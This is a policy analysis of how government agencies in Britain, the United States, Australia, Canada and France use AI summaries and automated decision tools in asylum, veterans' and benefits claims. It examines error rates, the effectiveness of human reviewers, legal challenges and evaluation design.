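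EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the group's view that both rates are "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%. That is fair for the 22% but less certain for the 15%. If the 203 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 20%, and the pilot's figure also has a margin of error.

The standard has also changed, which probably makes the live tool look better. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary. Illingworth found that a summary now fails only if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary. A specialist could still decide that a summary with a serious gap was no use for orientation.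 But a summary that left out only the police visit might well pass, since it would introduce the rest of the case accurately.

Specialists checked 203 summaries, which Open Rights Group estimates is 0.3% of the total. That estimate assumes about 70,000 cases over four months, but the tool was live for only three of those months, so on the same assumptions the share is closer to 0.4%. The real number of summaries may be much lower than either calculation implies, because only about 62,000 cases were awaiting an initial decision in September 2025. The Home Office could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the total. The checks can give a rough error rate if specialists chose the summaries at random, but most applicants still depend on their own decision-maker to notice a fault.

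The inbox provides the best available hint about whether decision-makers notice bad summaries. Illingworth reports that it received seven messages in four months. A small team of specialists found 45 failures in a sample of 203 summaries, more than caseworkers across the country reported. Many caseworkers may have spotted a bad summary and gone back to the transcript without telling anyone. That would protect the applicant, but the department would learn nothing from it. The figures don't show whether this happened or caseworkers noticed nothing.

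Monitoring of the policy search tool has weakened. In April, Norris said that experts were still testing it, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had stopped, according to EIN. Tuckett found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied" across the decision-making units, and that some staff had wrongly used Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters. This misuse gives the Home Office an argument for approved tools, since staff without them may turn to worse ones.

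There is no sign yet of faster decisions overall. According to Open Rights Group's analysis, average monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. The tools may not be the cause, because the backlog had already shrunk and decision-makers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year when Tuckett's inspectors looked. But if the tools save time on each case, other factors are outweighing the savings.

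### The legal opinion and the Home Office's reply

Three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, wrote the opinion for Open Rights Group. They think using AI in asylum cases, with proper safeguards and human review, could be compatible with the ban on returning people to torture or inhuman treatment. That ban requires a rigorous assessment of the risk.

Their firmest conclusion is that applicants are entitled to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and to see the summaries of their own interviews. They think the failure to tell applicants is likely to be unlawful. Showing applicants the summaries would also be a practical safeguard, because an applicant knows what she said and would notice if the summary left out the police visit.

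Their other conclusions depend more on the facts. Public authorities have a duty to make reasonable enquiries before they act, and the barristers think the Home Office risks breaching that duty if it hasn't properly measured the tools' accuracy and their effect on decisions. A decision could also be unlawful if the decision-maker relied on a summary that left out relevant evidence. To prove that, an applicant would probably need to see the summary and show that the decision-maker relied on it.

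The barristers also question why the Home Office needed a summary at all. A tool could instead index the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which the applicant describes torture. Such an index could still miss a passage, but decision-makers would have to read the applicant's own words to use it. The barristers also criticise the policy search tool for lacking source references, but they had assumed this, and the pilot's users reported that the tool did supply them.

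Each asylum appeal costs around £4,000, according to a press report. If an hour of a decision-maker's time costs £30, the 23 minutes saved per case are worth £11.50, and one extra appeal would cancel the saving on about 350 cases.

The Home Office told a freedom of information requester that it would not inform applicants about the summary because it is an additional aid and the decision-maker must still review the full transcript. In October 2026 a spokesperson said the tools "cannot be used in isolation" and only assist in "navigating interview records and policy information", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). But the summaries have no page references, so "navigating" does not describe their use well. If decision-makers saved the 23 minutes by skipping pages of the transcript, the department's reason for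 not informing applicants does not hold.

Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the principles in the government's AI Playbook and explained that the projects began as pilots. However, the playbook was published before the full rollout of either tool. The barristers doubt that the playbook as a whole binds the department directly, but they expect a court to consider it when judging whether the process was fair and reasonable.

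No court has ruled on any of this, but the Home Office has won one related dispute over access to information. In June 2026, the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) allowed it to withhold material about the evaluation of its pilots because the material concerned policy still in development and others had supplied some of it in confidence. The decision did not address whether the evaluation was sound.

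The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit, though its spokesperson said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations. The Chief Inspector's office has asked Open Rights Group for more information about the tools as it chooses its inspections for 2027. Its inspectors examined 102 asylum case files for their last report. If they examined another set of files and compared each AI summary with the interview transcript, they could see which facts the model had left out and whether the decision-maker had found them.

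## Veterans', Social Security and unemployment claims in the United States

The Office of Inspector General (OIG), the independent auditor of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), has already made this kind of comparison. It reopened samples of claims that automated tools had helped to process and checked the results against the evidence and the law. Its findings show the kinds of mistakes that VA's staff and quality teams missed, but they are not error rates for language models, because most of the claims tools it examined follow fixed rules.

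### Claims tools at Veterans Affairs

VA compensates veterans for illnesses and injuries that began or got worse during military service. The cost was over $195 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony from the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. VA reported 40 uses of AI in 2023 and 367 in December 2025, across the whole department. Officials and auditors have described these tools for claims:

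| Tool | Kind | Output | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating software | Fixed rules | A disability rating | A claims processor can override it |
| Blood pressure sheets | Automated search | A list of readings from the file | A rating specialist decides |
| Smart search | Search | Relevant passages in the file | A VA employee decides |
| Toxic exposure memos | AI that fills in a form | A memo needed for some claims | A VA employee decides |
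| Death benefit automation | Data extraction and fixed rules | A decision and a letter | For some claims, none before release |
| Planned claims assistants | Generative | Sorted documents and preliminary decisions | VA is still exploring these |

U.S. Medicine credits much of VA's recent success in cutting its backlog to a modernisation plan that includes these support tools. It also reports that Robert Orifici, a senior VA technology official, assured a House subcommittee that trained staff, rather than AI or automation, decide each disability claim.

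VA claims processors have a lot to know. To work out when payments should start, for example, they may need to consider where and when a veteran served and which illnesses the law links to which toxic exposures. In 2021, GAO found gaps in how VA set goals for processors' training, monitored whether they completed it and assessed the results. VA has since carried out eight of GAO's ten recommendations, but Thomas reports that it still has to show that it is following its plans for evaluating the training. A generative tool that proposes decisions would add to what the training must cover.

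### Death benefits that software decides alone

Orifici's assurance covers disability claims. VA also pays benefits to survivors of veterans whose deaths were linked to their service, and software has completed some of these claims from start to finish. It takes data from documents such as the death certificate, applies VA's rules, and produces the decision and the letter. VA did not fully explain this automation to Congress in its modernisation plan, according to VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026).

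The auditors reviewed decisions from September 2023 to August 2024. At least 2% had legal errors, which led to an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments. WHQR (2026), a public radio station in North Carolina, reported one of these errors. The system granted benefits because the veteran had service-connected hypertension, but the death certificate gave the cause of death as pulmonary hypertension, which is a different condition. VA OIG had sampled extra hypertension claims because early results suggested a problem with them. VA raised no concerns about the method during the review.

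Faults in the explanations were far more common. At least 8,000 decisions or letters left out "favorable findings", the points that VA had accepted in the survivor's favour, and had other problems such as incomplete summaries of the evidence. WHQR put the share of faulty letters at 98%. A survivor with such a letter could receive the right payment without knowing which parts of the case VA had accepted.

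VA had people checking the software's work, but they missed a fault in 98% of letters, even though almost any handful of letters would have contained it. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported that the checkers used a checklist covering whether the software had extracted data wrongly, ignored a requirement or granted a claim it shouldn't have. The auditors judged this insufficient and noted that the checkers had recommended no improvements to the automation. More checkers with the same checklist would probably have missed the fault too. This is a serious problem for the proposal to replace individual checks with a random sample, because reviewers find only the faults they look for.

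In July 2026, VA OIG accepted that VA had revised the checklist so that automated decisions get the same scrutiny as others. It kept open its recommendation to correct the automation itself. VA said it had already changed its procedures, but a further check of 20 decisions, a year after the original review period, had found similar errors.

The software also handles burial benefits, where its record was no better. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits* (2025) examined a statistical sample of 150 death benefit claims that automation had completed. From this sample, the auditors estimated that 83% of about 12,500 claims contained an error, according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. An error doesn't always mean a wrong payment. But VA staff write the software's rules and a separate technology office puts them into effect, so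 if that office is late, the software can apply an outdated rule to thousands of claims.

### How well people do the same work

Staff at VA often make errors too. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) covered cases in which staff proposed or decided to reduce a veteran's payments. It estimated that claims processors made at least one error in about 9,300 of 27,100 cases, or 34%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2% or the 98% for automated death claims, because the cases and the types of error differ. But it suggests that sending more claims to people would not by itself make decisions reliable.

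Having a second person review a decision does not guarantee that it is correct either. At VA, a senior representative is supposed to review the documents in a veteran's electronic file before authorising payment and releasing the decision. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) reports that one of them inaccurately authorised thousands of decisions. Review failed on a large scale in a process where people were supposed to check other people's work, and managers did not stop it in time. Critics of AI fear that review will also become nominal once a machine writes the draft.

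### Blood pressure readings and overrides

VA's blood pressure sheets are the closest match to the sentence missing from Anne Marsh's summary. VA decides blood pressure claims partly on a veteran's predominant reading, meaning the most common level. Suppose a file holds seven high readings and five normal ones, and the sheet omits four of the high ones. The rating specialist then sees three high readings and five normal ones. All eight are accurate, but together they wrongly suggest that the veteran's predominant reading is normal.

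VA introduced the system in December 2021, according to Fox News, before an expected surge of claims. Extracts from the audit in OrangeSlices AI's *VA OIG* show that the sheets were not comprehensive enough to help specialists decide accurately and "did not lessen" the work of reviewing all the evidence by hand. Auditors found inaccurate or inconsistent determinations in 16 of 60 claims, or 27%. With so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 40%, even if the auditors chose them at random.

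VA replied that the system made no final decisions. If that is right, rating specialists approved all 16 of the claims that auditors faulted, although they were supposed to review the underlying records. The audit can't show how much the sheets contributed to the problems, because it had no comparison group of specialists working without them.

Staff do override VA's rating software, but not always well. FedScoop reported that auditors found nearly 10,000 overrides between April and September 2024 that were unwarranted or poorly justified. These led to just over $67,000 in erroneous payments, less than $7 per override, so most of them probably didn't change what the veteran received. But processors had no clear written guidance, and without regular quality reviews they never learned whether their overrides were right. A large number of overrides is therefore not proof that staff are checking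 the software carefully.

### Generative tools in VA's hospitals

VA is further along with generative AI in health care than in claims. Its clinicians may enter patient information into two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and copy the output into a patient's record. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that VA offers clinicians general training but does not centrally evaluate their prompts or the resulting text. An earlier VA OIG review found no formal process for reporting and tracking safety problems with these tools.

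This matters for claims because health records are evidence. If a chat tool leaves a veteran's dizziness out of a clinical note and the clinician doesn't notice, a claims processor could later read the whole file carefully and find no mention of it. An accurate summary of the file would omit it too. To catch the mistake, the processor would need to know that a model had helped write the note, or the veteran would need to see the note and object.

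### Disability claims at Social Security

The Social Security Administration has used automated tools in disability claims for over a decade. One of them, Quick Disability Determination, is a predictive program that picks out claims where approval is very likely and the medical evidence is easy to obtain. Staff decide those claims first, and they still have the evidence when they do.

Its mistakes are therefore mostly delays, as with the British letter scanner. Shorey cites a criticism by the National Academy of Social Insurance, a policy organisation, that the program favours common medical conditions. Claimants with complicated psychiatric histories are less likely to benefit, and speeding up their claims would take more staff.

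A second tool checks draft appeal decisions for possible errors after staff have written them. In an invented example, it might flag a draft that accepts that a claimant can't sit for more than an hour but concludes that the claimant could do a desk job. Because staff read the file and write the draft themselves, they keep practising the skills that checking requires. If the software misses an error, the draft is no worse than it would have been without the tool, unless writers take less care because they expect the software to catch their mistakes.

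According to Shorey, experts regard these as some of the most successful uses of AI in government. Shorey gives no figures for how many of the flags are correct or how often writers act on them, so the advantage of this design is plausible but unmeasured.

### Nevada's draft rulings

Nevada has gone further than VA or Social Security by having a generative model draft rulings. When someone appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state official called a referee hears both sides and issues a written ruling. In 2024, the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) hired Google to build a tool that reads the hearing transcript and documents, searches state law and past cases, and recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. Under the plan described in Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the referee signs the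 ruling if they agree with it and revises it if they don't, and DETR investigates any discrepancy.

These referees have a big advantage over British asylum decision-makers, who may never have met the applicant. Carl Stanfield, DETR's chief information officer, told Route Fifty that referees "participated in that hearing, so they know what they're looking for" (*Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, 2025). A referee who heard a claimant say that her manager sent her home would probably notice if the draft said she walked out.

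Attending the hearing helps a referee less in checking the law. Stanfield also said that the tool can find law a referee "may never have seen before", and that the referee then verifies it. A referee new to that law can confirm that the cited rule exists and seems to fit, but may not know that a different rule fits better.

An error the referee misses could be hard to undo. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If the model invents a fact and the referee signs the ruling, the claimant may be unable to get the ruling overturned in court.

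Official accounts of the tool's progress and speed are difficult to reconcile:

| When | Status | Time for a ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, Gizmodo | Launch within several months | From several hours to five minutes in some cases |
| May 2025, Route Fifty | Apparently in use | Two minutes to draft, three to five to check |
| 2025, Nevada DETR | "Early results" | Up to 75% less |
| March 2026, The Nevada Independent | Launch in the coming weeks | Five minutes to draft, 10 to 30 to check |

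The third account is Nevada DETR's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025). The fourth and most detailed is The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. It reported that DETR was still testing the tool on old appeals, and that the tool had sometimes cited the wrong law and failed to use all the documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said the department had fixed both faults but that training the tool was "taking a lot longer than we thought". The results in the earlier accounts therefore probably came from tests.

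In June 2025, CDO Magazine (2025) reported a stronger statement from Nevada's chief information officer, who said an AI tool at DETR was 99.99% accurate and had sped up the review of unemployment claims 30-fold. If the statement referred to the appeals tool, it doesn't fit with the fact that DETR was still correcting basic errors nine months later.

Nevada also cleared most of its pandemic backlog before the tool launched, contrary to what Stanfield implied. The backlog had fallen from over 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000 by the time Gizmodo wrote about the planned launch. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* gave a higher figure of over 10,000 for 2024. Even the higher figure means a reduction of roughly three-quarters, which suggests that Nevada had considerable manual capacity before the launch.

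The time the tool saves depends on the case. According to the latest figures, a ruling takes 15 to 35 minutes with the tool, including the check, and 10 minutes to several hours by hand. A simple ruling could therefore take longer with the tool, while a three-hour ruling would take at least 145 minutes less. The tool would deliver the promised 75% saving only if the ruling took at least an hour by hand and 15 minutes with the tool, or at least two hours and 20 minutes by hand and 35 minutes with the tool. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the expected savings require a "very cursory" review. That is right for short cases but less so for long ones, where most of the saving comes from not writing the ruling from scratch. Still, hearings can last five hours, and a referee with 30 minutes would have to rely partly on memory.

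Nevada's contract requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct 90% of the time. A tool that just met this standard would get 100 of every 1,000 rulings wrong. If referees caught 80 of those errors, 20 wrong rulings would still go out. DETR wants the real accuracy to be somewhat higher, but the share of errors that referees catch matters just as much, and the contract standard doesn't measure it.

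The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece by the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, describes the tool as already in use. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results from live cases. Driscoll worries that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will be seen as a bottleneck. DETR's plan to investigate every disagreement could further discourage referees from rejecting drafts, if they find that agreeing saves them trouble. But if the department investigates the draft as well as the referee, the plan would also give it a better record of the tool's errors than the Home Office gets from its feedback inbox.

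### Colorado's test before deployment

Colorado tested its tool for drafting questions about unemployment claims against a control group before deciding whether to use it. When a worker says she quit over unsafe staffing and the employer says she stopped turning up, an adjudicator has to ask both of them more questions. The model suggests topics and drafts the questions. The adjudicator sees the topics and questions next to the original statements and can edit, delete or add questions.

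In the trial by Magesh and colleagues, eight adjudicators worked on past claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others. Members of the state's quality team then compared the questionnaires without knowing which ones had been written with the tool. The tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be due to chance, and made no detectable difference to average quality. Yet all eight called it useful, and half thought it saved them time. User surveys like the Home Office's are therefore weak evidence that a tool works.

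The trial also supports agencies' claims that their staff do more than approve drafts. Adjudicators left only 22% of the drafts unchanged, and the quality team clearly preferred the edited versions to the model's own. However, the adjudicators were relatively experienced, had no backlog to clear and knew that researchers were watching. The drafts contained no planted errors, so the trial can't show how many errors the adjudicators would have missed.

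The quality team preferred the model's unedited questions to those that staff had originally sent in the same cases, by 54% to 31%. It also preferred the questions that the trial's adjudicators wrote without the model to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The first comparison alone would have misled an agency about the case for automation, because much of the apparent gain may have come from having capable staff with enough time. The model was a small one that could run inside the state's own secure system. A current model might well do better, but an agency would still need a control group to find out.

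### The Roosevelt Institute's evidence on government workers

In a 2025 study for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Shorey is more pessimistic about the effects on staff. The study draws on news reports, academic papers, government documents and private discussions with technology companies, practitioners and researchers. It is not a survey of caseworkers, so it can identify ways AI might harm their work but can't show how common those harms are. It cites a survey in which over 75% of workers said AI had made some part of their job harder, but that survey covered workers in general.

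The study's most useful point is that a person checking an AI summary may not have direct access to its sources. New Hampshire has explored having chatbots question workers and employers in disputed unemployment claims and then summarise the answers for a human reviewer. The reviewer could overrule the summary but would never have spoken to the claimant. If a claimant hesitated over why she left her job, a caseworker interviewing her could ask another question, but a reviewer who read only "left for personal reasons" might have no reason to ask.

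Indiana had a similar problem before generative AI. Online forms and a call centre replaced interviews by experienced caseworkers, and the call centre's new staff were too inexperienced to handle the harder calls. Shorey, citing Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, reports that denials rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left. Indiana changed its staffing and its technology together, so the problems can't all be attributed to the software. But the errors helped drive away the people who knew how to correct them, and an agency can lose its ability to check its work this way without intending to.

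The study describes a more encouraging design from Los Angeles, where a nonprofit built a chatbot to help case managers navigate benefit rules. The county's handbook for just one programme is 417 pages long. The chatbot answers from approved documents and links to the original text, so a case manager can check a rule without searching for it. Pennsylvania has also agreed with a union to set up a group that will evaluate AI from the workers' point of view. Such a group could notice problems like Indiana's before the experienced staff leave.

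### Published figures on reviewers

| Agency | Reviewer errors | Overrides or edits | Staff for reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Veterans Affairs** | OIG estimates from samples | One OIG audit, covering six months of 2024 | No figure in Thomas's testimony |
| **Social Security** | None in Shorey's account | None in Shorey's account | None in Shorey's account |
| **Nevada** | A target for the tool, none for referees | A plan to investigate disagreements, no results | Two state workers per ruling, no total |
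| **Colorado** | Blind comparisons of quality in a trial | 22% of drafts unchanged, 1% discarded | Not part of the trial |

VA's figures are the most extensive, but they come from occasional audits. An audit can appear years after the decisions it covers, and by then staff may have repeated the same mistake thousands of times. VA could publish similar figures each quarter from its own quality reviews if it first made those reviews as demanding as the audits.

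Staffing figures would matter most during a surge in claims, when VA would be under the most pressure to rely on its tools and experienced staff would have little time to check them. In 2010, a change in the rules on Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, required VA to decide 260,000 new and previously denied claims. Thomas warns of further surges as VA considers linking more illnesses to military service.

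## Benefits agencies in Australia, Canada and continental Europe

Canada has already had the kind of surge that Thomas expects at VA. Applications for Canadian veterans' disability benefits rose by 92% in nine years, according to Veterans Affairs Canada's *Welcome Package for the Deputy Minister* (2026). The department secured permanent funding for about 300 staff and gave its decision-makers a model that summarises claims. France's employment service wants to use generative AI to inspect more jobseekers without hiring anyone. Australia took investigators out of debt calculation years before agencies had language models, and later had to cancel the debts.

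### What Robodebt shows

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme that ran from 2015 to 2019 at Centrelink, the benefits service that Services Australia now runs. It looked for people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the software compared old benefit records with tax returns and averaged each person's taxed income over the year. It calculated an overpayment from the difference between that average and the income the person had reported.

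Suppose a man earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other half of the tax year, truthfully reporting no income. The software spreads the A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so he appears to have A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when he was on benefits. His payslips would show that he earned the money before he claimed benefits, but the scheme had reduced human investigation of such discrepancies.

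A royal commission found in July 2023 that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and broken the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to an overview from the financial regulator APRA (2024). By then the government had settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that was based wholly or partly on averaging.

Robodebt shows how much harm an agency can do if it applies a wrong rule to everyone and cuts back on checking the results against the evidence. However, it used no language model. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of "a system of business rules" that was "extremely rigid". The scheme is therefore not evidence about omissions in summaries or how many of them a reviewer would catch.

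To be useful, a Robodebt reviewer needed the payslips, or the authority to stop a debt until someone had obtained them. A clerk who checked only the arithmetic would have approved the man's A$13,000 of undeclared income, because the sum is correct. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", which is too simple because it leaves out what that person needed. BTW Media points out that later versions of the programme involved staff more, but extra staff could not make averaging lawful.

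In one respect, Robodebt was easier to put right than a faulty summary tool would be. Anyone who read the averaging rule could see the flaw, and the government could identify the debts that depended on it. A summary tool may include the crucial sentence from one file and omit it from the next, so an agency would have to reopen the files to learn which decisions the omissions had affected.

### Australian agencies since Robodebt

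Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* commits the agency to having a human "in the loop" to check AI outputs, but only "where appropriate". It also commits the agency to training staff and to immediately pausing any system that stops meeting its requirements. The agency already uses automation to process some basic claims with predictable outcomes and is trying out AI in controlled environments, according to its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use*. Information Age's *Services Australia releases AI and automation strategy* reported that the agency handles about 9 million digital interactions a week. At that volume, pausing a system would only create a queue unless enough staff could take over its work.

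The Department of Veterans' Affairs is closer to using a model to read claimants' evidence. An earlier version of its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* said the department was not then using AI in claims processing. It has since built MyClaims, a prototype that extracts and summarises medical information from veterans' documents. iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs tests using AI to tackle 82,645 unprocessed claims* reported that the department was preparing a pilot. The current statement, reproduced in ANU Cybernetics' *Department of Veterans' Affairs*, describes a trial of a claims document reader that requires the veteran's consent and leaves staff responsible for decisions.

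The developers built MyClaims with synthetic data, as APS Academy's *Lunch and Learn* explains. This protects veterans' privacy, but invented medical files are probably tidier than real ones, which can contain faint scans, duplicates and conflicting opinions from doctors. Good results on invented files would be poor evidence of what the tool leaves out of a real one.

Meanwhile, the Department of Veterans' Affairs is adding claims support officers, who review claims and phone veterans to confirm which medical reports it holds, according to *From the Department*. These officers assist the officials who decide claims, rather than providing a new layer of expert review. But their calls can reveal gaps that reading the file would not, because a veteran may know about a specialist's report that never reached it.

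### The securities regulator's test of AI summaries

In 2024, Amazon Web Services tested AI summaries for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets. According to a press report in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the testers tried several models and chose Meta's Llama2-70B as the most promising. The model and ASIC staff summarised the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Both were instructed to focus on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation.

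Five assessors then scored the summaries without knowing that a model had written some of them. The human summaries earned 61 of 75 points (81%) and the model's earned 35 (47%), according to iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work*. Three assessors said afterwards they had suspected an AI trial. The reviewers found wrong information, misplaced context and missed emphasis, as Riotact (2024) reported. FST Media's *ASIC's GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* reported that ASIC shelved the tool straight after the pilot.

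These scores come from a test of five documents and one model from 2023, and current models are far stronger. In Colorado's more recent blind trial, assessors preferred a small model's questions to those that staff had originally sent. Writing questions is a different task from summarising, so that result doesn't overturn ASIC's, but it is a good reason not to cite the 47% as a fact about AI in general.

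The design of ASIC's trial remains more useful than its result. Assessors scored staff and model on the same scale, which showed that the human summaries lost points too, 14 in all. The Home Office has no comparable scores for caseworkers' summaries, so nobody can tell whether the 22% failure rate of its AI summaries is worse than the caseworkers' rate.

### Canada reads the whole file before refusing

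Veterans Affairs Canada began introducing its Claim Summary Tool on 17 February 2026. The tool reads an application and its supporting records and produces a structured summary with links to the original documents, according to the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026). Those links make invented facts much easier to catch than in the Home Office's summaries, which had no page references in the pilot.

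Veterans Affairs Canada is unusually frank in telling applicants what its staff may skip. If the summary supports a favourable decision, a decision-maker can approve the claim "without a full manual review of all documents". Otherwise, the decision-maker must read the entire file before finalising the decision. This rule guards against the worst consequence of an omission, a refusal based on an incomplete summary.

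The rule gives less protection to someone who is awarded too little. Suppose DWP used it for Anne Marsh. A summary that left out her hours of rest would give her 4 mobility points and no payment, so a case manager would have to read her questionnaire and should find the missing sentence. But if she also had 4 points for difficulty planning journeys, the summary would support the standard rate, and the case manager could approve that without seeing the sentence that would have qualified her for the enhanced rate. The Canadian department doesn't explain in its public description which route a partly successful claim takes.

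The rule also gives decision-makers with long queues a reason to approve claims, because approving from a summary takes less time than reading a file and refusing. Some veterans will probably receive money because the model got a fact wrong. The department may reasonably prefer that to refusing people who qualify, but it would have to reread a sample of approved files to estimate how much it pays in error.

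The department says it successfully tested the tool by comparing decisions made with and without it. This is a better test than asking staff whether they liked the summaries, but the department gives applicants no figures. The rate at which those decisions differed would also need a baseline, since two experienced officials may decide the same claim differently without the tool.

Veterans learn from their decision letters whether the tool helped to process their application, and they can request the summary. Asylum applicants in Britain get neither. But the veterans most likely to request the summary are those whose claims failed, and an official should already have read everything in their cases. Veterans who won a smaller award than the evidence justified have less reason to ask for it.

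This department has the clearest record of keeping expert staff of the agencies here. In 2024–25 it met its 16-week standard for only 47% of first applications, down from 69% the year before, and it attributes the fall partly to "the loss of some trained decision-makers". Sustained overtime between September 2025 and 10 March 2026 then cut the backlog from 19,641 claims to 12,202. Only some staff had the tool, and only for the last three weeks of that period, so most of the reduction must have come from people working longer hours. Overtime is a poor permanent arrangement, but the reduction showed that the department still had staff who could decide claims without a summary.

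Legal help for veterans who want to challenge a decision is shrinking at the same time. *Unions, MPs warn funding cuts could affect services for veterans* (Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the bureau that gives them free legal advice was about to lose 44% of its workforce, including 24 lawyers. The department replied that the money had been temporary and was meant to clear a backlog. Veterans keep the same appeal rights, but may wait longer for a lawyer who can spot what a decision-maker missed.

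### France plans more inspections with the same staff

France Travail, the national employment service, checks whether people on its register are looking for work. In June 2026 its managers gave the service's AI ethics committee a presentation on a generative AI tool for the inspectors who do this. La Quadrature du Net, a campaign group that wants France Travail to withdraw the project, published the presentation in *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026).

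In the first stage, the tool would analyse a jobseeker's file and give the inspector a summary and "points of attention" to help prepare the conclusions of the check. A separate algorithm would help choose whom to inspect. France Travail had tested this algorithm on 7,000 files, according to Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi* (2026). La Quadrature du Net expects the inspector's job to shrink to approving sanctions.

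The managers aim to complete 1.5 million checks in 2027, 400,000 more than in 2026, with constant staffing. If the same number of inspectors work the same hours, the average time for each check would have to fall by about 27%. The managers present the tool as one contribution, so it need not provide all of that saving. But any time inspectors spend comparing summaries with files makes the target harder to reach.

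Suppose a jobseeker told her adviser in March that she had stopped applying for three weeks to care for her father. A summary might record only "no applications in March". Under a rule like Canada's, the inspector would read the adviser's notes before imposing a sanction. That would protect her, and inspectors could still save time by skipping the full notes only when they found nothing wrong.

The managers want to make checks systematic by 2030. La Quadrature du Net describes a model that might choose people to check, question them by email or text message, and send only suspicious cases to inspectors. Questioning people by message is the group's forecast of what the technology would allow. The group compares the plan with the French family benefits fund, CAF, which reports that over 27 million of its 28.7 million checks are automated. CAF's software already compares claimants' declarations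 with other records and triggers further checks when they don't match. The cost of human checks limits their number, and the group fears that a model able to read a whole file would remove that limit.

France Travail's advisers have more experience with generative AI than its inspectors do. Trials of ChatFT, which answers questions about the rules and drafts replies to jobseekers' emails, began in May 2024, according to the trade union Solidaires (2024). All 55,000 advisers have had access to it since the end of 2024, according to *France Travail makes AI a new accelerator*, a page by the supplier Sopra Steria.

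AI training in the French public service appears to lag behind AI use. In a government survey of 1,867 public employees by modernisation.gouv.fr (2026), 89% used AI at work but only 31% said their employer had trained them. Keen users may have been more likely to answer an online questionnaire about AI, so the real share of users is probably lower.

In April 2026, three French inspectorates recommended training at three levels, workforce planning for the most exposed jobs, and continuous supervision of the tools in *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026). They also recommended model contracts that guarantee "reversibility". This would help an agency leave a supplier, but the agency could still have nobody able to do the work without AI.

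### Why the agencies differ

| | Robodebt, Australia | MyClaims, Australia | Claim Summary Tool, Canada | Inspection tool, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Calculate debts from averaged income | Summarise medical evidence | Summarise disability claims | Summarise jobseekers' files |
| **Reviewer** | More staff involvement in later versions | Officials who decide claims | Decision-maker, with a full reading before any refusal | Inspector, who approves sanctions |
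| **Training in checking** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, though expert staff helped design the summaries | Unknown |
| **Published errors** | Government cancelled all averaged debts | None known | A successful test, without figures | None known |
| **What remains of the older process** | Less investigation of discrepancies | Staff still decide | Staff able to read whole files, with permanent funding for about 300 | The same number of inspectors for more checks |

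Legal duties partly explain how open agencies are about their tools. Canada requires an impact assessment even for tools that only assist an official, and the assessment for the summary tool is dated the day the rollout began. In France, the AI Act's oversight rules don't apply to benefits systems yet, and the public learned the details of the inspection tool from a campaign group.

Labour protections seem to have given French staff more information than influence. Solidaires described the 2024 trials by citing a file prepared for the staff representatives' committee. But Letier and colleagues found that dialogue with staff about technology was still uncommon. Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle : France Travail réinvente le travail des conseillers* (2026) reports that unions at France Travail were still asking for more guarantees in June 2026.

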